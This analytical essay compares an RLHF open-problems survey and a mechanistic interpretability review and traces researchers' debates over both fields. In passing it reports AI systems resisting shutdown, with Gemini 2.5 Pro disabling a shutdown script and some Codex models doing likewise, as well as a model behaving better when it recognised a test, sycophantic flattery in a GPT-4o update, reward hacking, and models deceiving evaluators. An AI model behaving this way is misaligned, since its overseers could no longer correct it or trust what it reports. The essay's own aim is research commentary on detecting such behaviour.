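The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, six of them from Apollo Research. Lee Sharkey managed the project and, where necessary, combined the contributors' perspectives. Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing, writing and editing, and most of the others are credited with helping to draft and edit sections. According to a note under the abstract, the text is a synthesis of the authors' views by Apollo Research on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, and does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or institution. Schmidt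 Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work and gave feedback on it.

From this disclaimer a reader learns that nobody who signed the review thereby endorsed every sentence in it. The reader does not learn who dissented, from which claims, or whether anyone dissented at all. Large groups can hardly avoid some dissent. If each of the 29 authors had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing with a given claim, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agreed would be

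$$0.95^{29} \approx 0.23.$$

For 32 authors, the figure is 0.19. The RLHF survey's lack of a disclaimer does not make unanimity more likely. Either group could have polled its authors on each main claim or printed signed objections, as courts do with dissenting judgments, but neither did.

Casper and Eric Michaud signed both documents, so the two are not completely independent. The overlap is small, at two people out of 59.

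The papers by Casper and colleagues and Sharkey and colleagues both passed peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would find the paper interesting. A reviewer can answer yes to both questions and still think that "fundamental" is the wrong word for a problem, so acceptance is weak evidence that the reviewers shared either group's framing.

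In a comment on *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the forum post that announced the RLHF survey, a researcher who had worked on RLHF complained that several key citations were missing. The reply promised to consider adding them. The complaint was not about the survey's division of problems into tractable and fundamental.

### Four ways to state a claim

Neither group grades its claims by how it handles disagreement. The scheme below is a reader's own, and so are all the gradings that follow from it. It has four grades:

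- A reported dispute cites sources on both sides.
- An attributed claim has named researchers as the subject of the sentence, as in "Smith and Jones argue that".
- An unattributed hedge expresses doubt without naming anyone who disagrees.
- A plain assertion has neither a hedge nor a named researcher as its subject.

The grade depends on the sentence that states the claim or the main reason for it, not on the heading above it. Bracketed citations do not count as attribution, because both surveys use them almost everywhere, and neither do researchers who appear only as the source of an example. The table covers the ten problems that Casper and colleagues call fundamental and the eight limitations of sparse dictionary learning that Sharkey and colleagues list.

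| Document | Claim | Grade | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF survey | People cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Attributed claim | "argue that human feedback alone will not be sufficient" |
| RLHF survey | Policies can mislead evaluators | Plain assertion | "will actively be incentivized by RLHF" |
| RLHF survey | Quality trades off against cost | Plain assertion | "there are always limited resources available" |
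| RLHF survey | Richness trades off against efficiency | Plain assertion | "will lead to policies that have a high median performance" |
| RLHF survey | A reward function cannot easily represent one person's values | Reported dispute (borderline) | "might be unwarranted" |
| RLHF survey | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Plain assertion | "a fundamentally misspecified problem" |
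| RLHF survey | Reward models can generalise badly | Plain assertion | "are prone to causal confusion" |
| RLHF survey | Optimising an imperfect reward leads to hacking | Attributed claim | "prove under mild conditions that reward hacking should be expected" |
| RLHF survey | Policies can fail in deployment | Plain assertion | "can learn to competently pursue the wrong goal" |
| RLHF survey | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Plain assertion | "have an incentive to seek power when possible" |
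| Interpretability review | Reconstruction errors are too high | Attributed claim | "decreased GPT-2 small performance by 10%" |
| Interpretability review | Large models are expensive to analyse | Unattributed hedge | "will probably be relatively expensive to train" |
| Interpretability review | The method assumes linear representation | Reported dispute (borderline) | "this definition has since been refuted" |
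| Interpretability review | Sparsity is a poor stand-in for interpretability | Unattributed hedge | "this assumption may not necessarily hold" |
| Interpretability review | The arrangement of features goes unexplained | Unattributed hedge | "Comprehending this may be necessary" |
| Interpretability review | Some architectures are hard to analyse | Unattributed hedge | "it is not immediately obvious how to decompose" |
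| Interpretability review | The method decomposes activations, not mechanisms | Plain assertion | "are not the mechanisms themselves" |
| Interpretability review | Latents may lack the concept a user needs | Unattributed hedge (borderline) | "It is unclear what causes this problem" |

Seven of the ten claims about RLHF are graded as plain assertions and none as hedges. Of the eight claims about sparse dictionary learning, one is a plain assertion and five are hedges.

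A reader who only skimmed the headings, however, would find the two groups about equally confident. All ten headings in the RLHF survey are plain assertions, as are all but the last of the eight in the interpretability review, which contains "may".

Casper and colleagues admit uncertainty about facts mainly when they discuss problems they label tractable. In those discussions, they write that it is unclear why ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, how much RLHF causes sycophancy, how feasible it is for evaluators to poison the data, and how far a reward model's evaluation depends on incidental choices in training the policy. Their doubts about the "fundamental" label appear in a footnote and an appendix.

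This pattern may arise partly because claims about what caused a bias require measurement, whereas arguments for a fundamental limit often rest on a general principle, such as the finiteness of data. But Casper and colleagues use the fundamental problems to argue that developers need something besides RLHF, so their most consequential claims have the fewest qualifications.

A survey can reasonably assert a claim without citing disagreement when hardly anyone would dispute it, as with the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback. But Casper and colleagues cite five works in support of their claim about power-seeking and none that questions it, although the theorems behind the claim do not establish it for RLHF.

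Even when a survey names its sources, those sources may include its own authors. For reward hacking, Casper and colleagues name two theoretical papers. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger co-wrote one, Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the other, and all three also co-wrote the survey. This does not weaken the proofs, but the citations do not show that people outside the group accept the survey's reading of them.

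### Borderline cases

In the RLHF survey, the passage on one person's values comes closest to reporting a dispute. Casper and colleagues cite David Silver and colleagues for the reward hypothesis, that a numerical reward can express any goal. They then cite four works for the view that relying on it might be unwarranted. The title of one of the four calls it a response to Silver and his co-authors, and another is titled "The reward hypothesis is false". In the text, however, Casper and colleagues don't say that these researchers disagree or explain either side's argument. A stricter reader could call the passage a hedge, which would leave the ten claims without any reported dispute.

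The citations also make the dispute look more one-sided than it is. One of the four works, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, sets out the conditions that a person's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than simply affirming or rejecting it. This leaves the narrower question of whether human values meet those conditions, which the survey's readers would have to identify for themselves.

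Sharkey and colleagues report more of the disagreement over the linear representation hypothesis. They cite the researchers who refuted its early, one-dimensional version and those who restated it. They also cite evidence against the strong version, which covers all concepts, and evidence for the weak version, which covers only some. These two sets of evidence are compatible, so the only dispute in the passage is the one over the early version, which was already settled.

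The limitation about missing concepts could count as an attributed claim, since Sharkey and colleagues name the researchers who looked for a latent for refusing harmful requests. But that finding concerns a single concept, and Sharkey and colleagues offer it as a clue to the cause. They give no source for the general claim that a suitable set of latents is absent "more often than not". This limitation's heading, which includes the word "may", is the only one of the eight that is more cautious than the text below it.

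Sharkey and colleagues make only one plain assertion about sparse dictionary learning, that it describes activations and not mechanisms. The rival method, parameter decomposition, was designed to overcome this limitation. The assertion is indisputable in one sense, because activations are not weights. Whether researchers should want to decompose weights is debatable, and in support of doing so Sharkey and colleagues cite only a piece that two of them wrote.

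"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" makes its firmest statement about method in a heading, outside the eight limitations. The heading calls reverse engineering "necessary", and the paper cites nobody who disagrees. Its evidence is that networks often solve problems in unfamiliar ways. A model 1 per cent the size of GPT-3 predicts the next token better than people do, and some image models recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. These cases show that researchers need ways to find cues they did not expect, but not that they must split a network into parts to do so. They could discover the model's use of fingers by covering different regions of the photograph and watching when its answer changes.

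### The dispute over subspace patching

Sharkey and colleagues give one sentence to a dispute between Aleksandar Makelov et al. and Zhengxuan Wu et al. over a refinement of activation patching, the technique of replacing an internal activation and observing the output.

If a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, researchers may want to replace only the part of an activation that lies along that direction. If $h$ is the original activation, $h^*$ is the activation from another input and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

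$$h_{\text{new}} = h + v\,v^\top (h^* - h).$$

Researchers can use distributed alignment search, a method introduced by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, to look for a suitable direction $v$. The method adjusts $v$ until patching changes the output the way a change in the concept should. If the search succeeds, a natural conclusion is that the network represents the concept along $v$.

In 2023 Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this conclusion can be wrong. For example, suppose a network receives a number $x$ and has three hidden units, with activations $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The first unit carries $x$ but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

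Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 3, along the direction midway between the first two units. The original activations are (1, 0, 1) and the difference between the two runs is (2, 0, 2). The part of that difference along the chosen direction is (1, 1, 0), so the patched activations are (2, 1, 1) and the output is

$$2 \times 1 + 1 = 3.$$

The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 3, yet it never uses this route in normal operation. The patch has moved information from a unit that doesn't affect the output into one that is usually inactive. A further test reveals the problem. If the researcher copies the full activations of the first two units from the other run, the activations become (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

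Makelov and his co-authors reported the same effect in real language models, both in working out who received a gift and in recalling facts, and called it an interpretability illusion. On the gift task, they also showed a case where the technique worked as intended, because earlier circuit research had indicated where to look. They advised asking for more evidence than a successful patch before concluding that a network uses a direction.

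Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in January 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A test based on that definition could then reject explanations that Makelov and his co-authors themselves considered sound. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the method, but credited the examples with moving the field forward.

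The two groups agree on the arithmetic of the small example but disagree about what it implies. They disagree partly about definitions, specifically whether an explanation fails whenever a patch works through a part of the network that is normally silent. Which parts are normally silent depends on the inputs, because a unit that is silent on one set of prompts may be active on another. The groups also disagree about how often the problem arises when researchers train and test the method carefully. Further experiments could settle that, but only after the two groups agree on what to count.

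Sharkey and colleagues describe this dispute differently in three sections of the interpretability review. In the section on circuits, they write that Makelov's group "argue" that the method may produce illusions and that Wu's group contests the findings. In the section on validation, they cite the 2023 paper as an example of convincing interpretations that "later turned out to be false", without mentioning the reply. In the section on probes, they include distributed alignment search among methods that "can identify causal mediators of concepts", without mentioning the criticism.

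Nanda, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, are both co-authors of the review. Different people drafted different sections, so each passage may reflect its drafter's view. The disclaimer allows for such differences, but it doesn't help a reader who has seen only one of the three passages.

### Unknown facts and divided opinion

Five of the gradings in the table are hedges, which can mean either that nobody knows the answer or that people disagree about it. Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that a method will work on large models. If all ten say 50 per cent, they agree that the outcome is uncertain. If five say 5 per cent and five say 95, the average is still 50, but they disagree sharply. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to assess the evidence and the degree of agreement separately.

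Four of the five hedged limitations in the interpretability review concern unknown facts. For instance, nobody knew whether the computing power needed for dictionaries grows faster or more slowly than the size of the model, but a team with enough of it could find out by training dictionaries for models of several sizes. In the fifth limitation, on sparsity, Sharkey and colleagues instead note in brackets that "it is debated whether" feature splitting, in which general latents break up in larger dictionaries, is a problem at all.

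They do not say who takes part in that debate or what each side argues. One side could argue that splitting is like drawing a more detailed map, which is no less accurate than a coarse one. The other could answer that a method meant to find a network's basic units should not return different units whenever someone enlarges the dictionary. More data would not settle this, because the two sides want different things from a dictionary.

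Sharkey and colleagues report "broad agreement" that how to decompose networks into atomic units "remains a central problem", and cite as evidence the large amount of effort researchers have devoted to it. Effort is an indirect measure of opinion. A doctoral student may work on sparse autoencoders because the software is free and the supervisor knows the subject, and researchers who consider the question unimportant are likely to work on something else. The agreement is also only about the question's importance, so people who share it can still disagree about every proposed answer, including whether atomic units exist.

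Sharkey and colleagues use "lack consensus" to describe a third situation, in which interpretability researchers have not agreed on which networks to study in great depth. Biologists study a few species, such as the fruit fly, this way so that they can check new results against old ones. A good candidate network would be cheap to use, representative of many systems, and open in code and training data, with several copies trained from different random starting points. The usual choices, such as GPT-2 or a small network that does modular addition, meet only some of these conditions. The review does not cite anyone who argues for one network over another, so this looks more like a lack of coordination than a dispute.

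The review does cite both sides of other disputes, though very briefly. One concerns attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Sharkey and colleagues cite six papers for the claim that an adversary can manipulate a model or an input to produce any map at all. They add in a footnote that Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König do not think this undermines the maps, because such attacks are very unlike the problems that interpreters face in practice.

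Another is about whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Sharkey and colleagues cite Jason Wei and colleagues for the observation, followed only by "though also see" and a reference to Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer's group had argued that many apparent jumps come from the choice of measure. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent, the share of fully correct answers rises from

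$$0.80^{20} \approx 0.01 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

The model improves gradually, but on this measure the ability seems to appear suddenly. Readers would have to follow the reference to learn that the two papers disagree about whether there is a sudden change to explain. This matters because the review lists predicting new abilities among the field's goals.

### Critics of the field and the conclusion

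Sharkey and colleagues report disagreement most fully in Section 4.2, on social and philosophical problems, where they name critics, give some of their reasons and answer them. They quote Krishnan (2020), who argues that unfair or unsafe systems may have remedies that involve no interpretability, so researchers who treat uninterpretability as the problem rule those remedies out in advance. Sharkey and colleagues concede that their methods do not currently outperform alternatives that ignore a model's internals, but they answer that methods with roughly equal results could still be useful, alone or in combination, and might soon improve.

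Part of the criticism comes from inside the group. Sharkey and colleagues write that "some argue" that interpretability research has failed to produce competitive techniques, and one of the two sources they cite is a 2022 paper led by Stephen Casper, who is also an author of the review. The disclaimer hides this kind of disagreement, since readers cannot tell from the text that the critics and the people answering them overlap.

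Sharkey and colleagues are much blunter when they disagree with an outsider. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords committee that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem of AI models. Sharkey and colleagues call this claim false, without hedging. All 29 authors could presumably agree on that, since they were compiling a long list of problems the field had not yet solved.

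The review also warns in Section 4.2 that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. Several of its authors worked for AI companies, and its first page lists every author's employer. The review does not apply the warning to its own choice of topics, including how much space it gives to a method that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both developed.

Sharkey and colleagues no longer name the critics in their conclusion. They turn Krishnan's objection that some problems may not need interpretability into a recommendation to compare interpretability methods with other approaches. They offer a compromise between people who want scientific understanding and people who want useful tools, predicting that progress will be fastest if the field pursues both. They give no evidence for this prediction, and a group with a limited budget would still have to decide how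 much to spend on each.

The conclusion treats sparse dictionary learning similarly, calling it "promising" but saying that it faces practical limitations and "deeper conceptual challenges". Researchers who plan to improve sparse autoencoders and those who plan to abandon them could both agree with this description.

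## Disputes over whether each research programme is worth pursuing

In their own blog posts and comments, some people who co-wrote the two main surveys questioned the usual assumption behind a list of open problems, that someone should solve them. They and their critics argued about whether researchers should work on RLHF or mechanistic interpretability at all, given the harm the work might do and the other uses of their time.

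### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when some AI safety researchers thought the work had done more harm than good. His premise is that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people rate a system's actions, perhaps with AI help, and train the system to produce highly rated ones. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

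Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they were not interested in the deeper difficulties. Christiano wanted to remove the mundane obstacles. He also saw RLHF as a step towards more ambitious proposals, such as debate, because they too need a reward learned from an expensive overseer. He added that researchers learn more about a failure by building a system and studying it than by arguing over whether the failure will occur.

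Kenton and colleagues later built their debate training on reinforcement learning from a judge's verdicts, which partly supports Christiano. But in the discussion below the post, Christiano concedes that he misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have worked on something else until companies developed RLHF for their own reasons.

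### Faster commercial AI and hidden failures

Critics mainly argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. One critic, Oliver, estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was easy to use and few people had noticed how good language models had become, and that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

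Oliver and Christiano were partly using different totals. Oliver put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Oliver guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money went more directly towards general AI. If RLHF accounts for half of that, it brought advanced AI forward by four to eight weeks. These are all guesses, but they shift the dispute from whether RLHF was harmful to whether its benefits justified advanced AI arriving a few weeks sooner.

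Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became an accidental test of whether commercial chatbots need RLHF in February 2023. Oliver believed, based on a guess by the writer Gwern, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its aggressive behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were not commercially viable. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that some earlier models without RLHF did not. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. That would explain both sides' impressions, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot has to worry about its worst answers.

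Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF did harm unless other people would have developed it anyway, in which case it made no difference. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He added that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start with little downside. His concession about debate weakens this defence, because the follow-up methods did not yet work well during those years.

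The other criticism was that RLHF hides failures by training models to avoid whatever looks bad. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a complaint that the method trains models to do whatever makes a person press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train one under a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. Wen and colleagues later did something similar by giving evaluators only a few minutes and comparing their verdicts with the correct answers. Christiano also doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for deeper solutions, because cruder fixes were available. However, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 supports the critics, because OpenAI released a model that flattered users partly because users approved of it.

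Casper and colleagues discuss whether RLHF research is worth pursuing in about a paragraph of their 2023 survey. They cite Christiano's view that RLHF is a basic solution that makes harder problems easier to work on, and reply that RLHF's effect on AI capabilities has become more prominent than its effect on safety. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

The survey's labels therefore don't indicate whether solving a problem would be beneficial. Better policy optimisation, which Casper and colleagues call tractable, would improve almost any commercial model. Christiano still favours work on RLHF, but he does not consider every improvement to it beneficial and wants researchers to show that their work addresses an important failure. He recommends, for example, training AI systems to answer correctly where human overseers can't easily judge the results. Casper and colleagues call that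 problem fundamental, so Christiano's priorities can be the reverse of what the label "tractable" suggests.

### An engineer's test of interpretability

In February 2023, five months before the RLHF survey appeared, Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts. He argued that if a main goal of interpretability research is to help people align highly intelligent systems in high-stakes settings, the field should be producing tools that help with real problems. He saw a large gap between how much research the field produced and how much of it engineers used.

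Casper wanted to change how the field measures success. In an interview with Filan (2023), he discusses a benchmark he helped develop, which tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, faults deliberately hidden in a network. For example, a Trojan might make an image classifier label any picture containing a certain sticker as a bus. Because researchers know what is hidden, they can check whether a tool finds it instead of judging whether its output looks plausible.

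He also objected to judging interpretability more leniently than other methods. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, quotes his advice "not to grade different classes of solutions each on different curves". As an example, Segerie notes that researchers that summer found prompts that broke the safety training of leading chatbots without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspects the AI safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same result by studying those internals.

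The best reply is that useful results may be the wrong test for a young science. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point in a comment on Segerie's post, writing that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) accepts that an engineer might reasonably wait and see, but says they should hope somebody else is doing the research. Both replies justify having some people in the field, but they don't help a funder decide how many, or when to conclude that a line of work has failed.

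Casper's criticism is compatible with his signing the 2025 review, because he wanted interpretability researchers to change how they worked rather than stop. Under his standard, most of the review's problems would remain on the list, but their order of importance might change.

### Segerie's broader case

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who also co-authored the RLHF survey, went further, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. He still wanted some people to work on interpretability, and he warned readers that he had chosen to err towards claims that were too strong.

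Segerie's most confident argument is against enumerative safety, the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. He objects that a single feature is neither safe nor dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun in a photograph. Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, come from many ordinary parts working together, and may depend partly on things outside the network, as when a model follows instructions in a document it has looked up. He thinks moving from features to circuits doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to judge parts in isolation.

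Segerie also doubts that interpretability can reveal deception in advance. He quotes Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, who compares a deceptive model to a factory-cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still act if the chance came. Researchers could therefore search its activations thoroughly and find no such plan.

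One answer is to create the opportunity in a test and see what the model does, but a capable model may recognise the test. Theorists have also argued that a network could hide deception so well that no analysis of its weights would reveal it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that this may not occur in trained networks even if it is possible in principle, because training finds only learnable algorithms. This is plausible, but it leaves open how well researchers could detect the kinds of deception that networks do learn.

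Segerie also argues that interpretability can give a false sense of control, and that insights into how models work can help companies build more capable ones. The field also attracts many newcomers. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability, and at one organisation's hackathons it drew about three times as many participants as other subjects did. Segerie would rather have some of these people work on AI governance or on attacking models to expose their faults. He was less sure that senior researchers were also too concentrated in the field.

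A list of 200 problems for newcomers and a 36-page review both compare interpretability projects mainly with one another, so neither can settle whether mechanistic interpretability is worth pursuing. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing their methods against alternatives, but a method can outperform the alternatives and still be a poor use of the next researcher's time if a hundred others are already improving it.

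### A list that left interpretability out

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar judgement but did not state it in his 2021 list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In a comment on a December 2025 post by DeepMind researchers, he wrote that he had left interpretability off the list because he was sceptical of the mechanistic approach.

In a 2025 article, "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability", Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that scientists usually study complex systems from the top down, through large-scale patterns, and that AI researchers should do the same. The best reply is Sharkey and colleagues' earlier argument for reverse engineering, that a network may use concepts people lack. How often that matters for safety is an open question.

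Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more interpretability research in his 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability". A set of notes on the essay, *Dario Amodei — The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives two of his reasons. Developers who don't know why a model acts as it does will struggle to detect deception or power-seeking, and the law requires explanations for some uses of AI, for instance in finance. The first reason shows that understanding models would be valuable. Hendrycks and Segerie can accept that and still doubt that the mechanistic approach can provide this understanding. A bank could meet the legal requirement in the second reason by using a simpler model that it can already explain.

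### Two cases from 2025

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes two investigations that provide evidence on Segerie's claim that other methods usually work better.

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. In ordinary tests before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent. When Jack Lindsey's team suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, using a vector derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Behavioural tests alone were misleading, and access to the model's internals partly corrected the result.

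The vector might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues think this is unlikely here but say researchers must check for it. They also note that sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this simple vector.

The second case favours Segerie. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. They reached this explanation without examining the model's activations.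 Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

The two cases suggest that Segerie's rule is too strong, though it is a reasonable default. Examining the model's internals helped most where its behaviour was no longer informative.

### Partial or full understanding

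Nanda himself had moved towards Segerie's position. Speaking to Wiblin in July 2025, he no longer expected to reverse engineer AI models fully, and thought that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful alongside other methods. Read literally, that means catching about 81 per cent of the occasions on which a model uses a concept. If a second, independent method caught 70 per cent of dangerous cases, the two together would miss

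$$0.19 \times 0.30 \approx 0.06,$$

or about 6 per cent. The result depends on independence. Two methods that both fail on the same well-hidden behaviour would miss far more.

In December, Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had given up the goal of complete reverse engineering. They now start with a goal that matters for the safety of future systems, then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. For example, to prepare for hidden goals in future models, one group of researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and another can try to discover it. They advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompts and probes, and developing new ones only when those fail.

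The team's main reason is its experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had reduced their reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. The team learned more from trying the method on tasks, including the probe experiments after which it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. It also wants research to produce useful results within about ten years, and believes that frequent feedback speeds up even longer projects.

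Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave two reasons to aim for full understanding. First, several explanations can fit the same behaviour, especially if a model is scheming, and knowing the mechanism can show which one is right. Second, developers who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on future systems, which may look very different from current ones.

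Gao argues that ambitious research does get feedback. Researchers can test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations and checking whether the model still performs the task. On the strictest measures, he says, every existing technique scores zero, so the field has much room to improve. A 2022 circuit for working out who received a gift used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

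The comparison makes the newer work look somewhat better than it is, because Gao's team trained new models to have few connections, whereas the earlier researchers interpreted an existing model. Gao acknowledges the difference but expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

A critic in the discussion of Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because an AI system contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The critic said that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, and that if Gao settles for good approximate answers, he is doing pragmatic interpretability. A supporter replied that pragmatic methods have a lower ceiling. They usually detect a warning signal, which may fail once developers train a model against it, whereas fuller understanding might let developers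 correct the cause.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues call reverse engineering "one bet among several" and don't want it to stop, while Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. They mainly disagree about what counts as progress in the meantime. Gao would count a more faithful explanation of a small model as progress, even if the method cannot scale to a large one. Nanda and colleagues want evidence that the explanation helps with some task.

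Nanda and colleagues' best example, Lindsey's work on Claude, doesn't entirely support their method. The work began because Lindsey was curious about what would happen if he steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. He told Nanda's team that tasks help him check a finding but seldom help him reach one. Nanda and colleagues answer that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so most researchers need stricter limits, such as reviewing an exploratory project after two weeks.

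Ngo repeated his earlier objection in the comments, asking whether Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories. Rohin Shah, whose discussions with Nanda's team had influenced the post, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Famous breakthroughs are a biased sample for comparing incremental and open-ended work, because people forget the open-ended projects that led nowhere.

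### The argument after December 2025

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a response to both posts, agrees with the pragmatic side that researchers must ground their work in actual behaviour, but argues that each approach is missing something. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda and associates Lee Sharkey with it. Sharkey was also developing parameter decomposition, a clear attempt at fuller understanding, so the same researcher can fit both labels.

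Both kinds of work continued in 2026. Posts that link to Gao's include a January collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters and a June report on a workshop about statistical physics for ambitious interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small but complete language model. None of this work shows that researchers will fully understand the largest models.

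*The pragmatic interpretability trap* describes the main risk of the pragmatic approach. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and researchers who do it must compete on tasks with people who don't. Over time, the methods that perform best on tasks survive, whether or not they explain anything. The post advises researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Nanda and colleagues can reply that a proxy task may itself test understanding, as the hidden-goal exercise does. But someone who finds the hidden goal by searching the training data has passed the test without understanding the model, and Nanda and colleagues admit that some solutions came close to this.

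### What counts as mechanistic

Part of this dispute is about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of the term in 2024. Some people use it for the study of a network's causal mechanisms, and others for any research on a network's internals. It can also refer to the work of a particular community of researchers, or loosely to all interpretability research. Under the community-based definition, the same experiment could count as mechanistic interpretability when one person runs it but not when another does.

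Nanda and colleagues take "mechanistic" to mean using a model's weights or activations, and "interpretability" to mean trying to understand or explain its behaviour.

| Evidence used | To understand or explain behaviour | For another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Work with model internals, such as steering Claude |
| Inputs and outputs only | Black-box interpretability, such as reading Gemini's written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

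They now work in every part of the table except the last cell, which they say is a broader scope than mechanistic interpretability. They also doubt that sparse autoencoders count as reverse engineering, because the errors are too large and the method describes representations instead of mechanisms. Much of the 2025 review's discussion of decomposition would therefore concern a neighbouring field under the narrowest definition.

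Sharkey and colleagues avoid that result by defining the field broadly enough to include probes and steering. But their definition still requires studying a network's mechanisms, so it excludes the Gemini investigation. Researchers could resolve many such cases by reading what a model writes, but none of that work would count as progress on the review's list.
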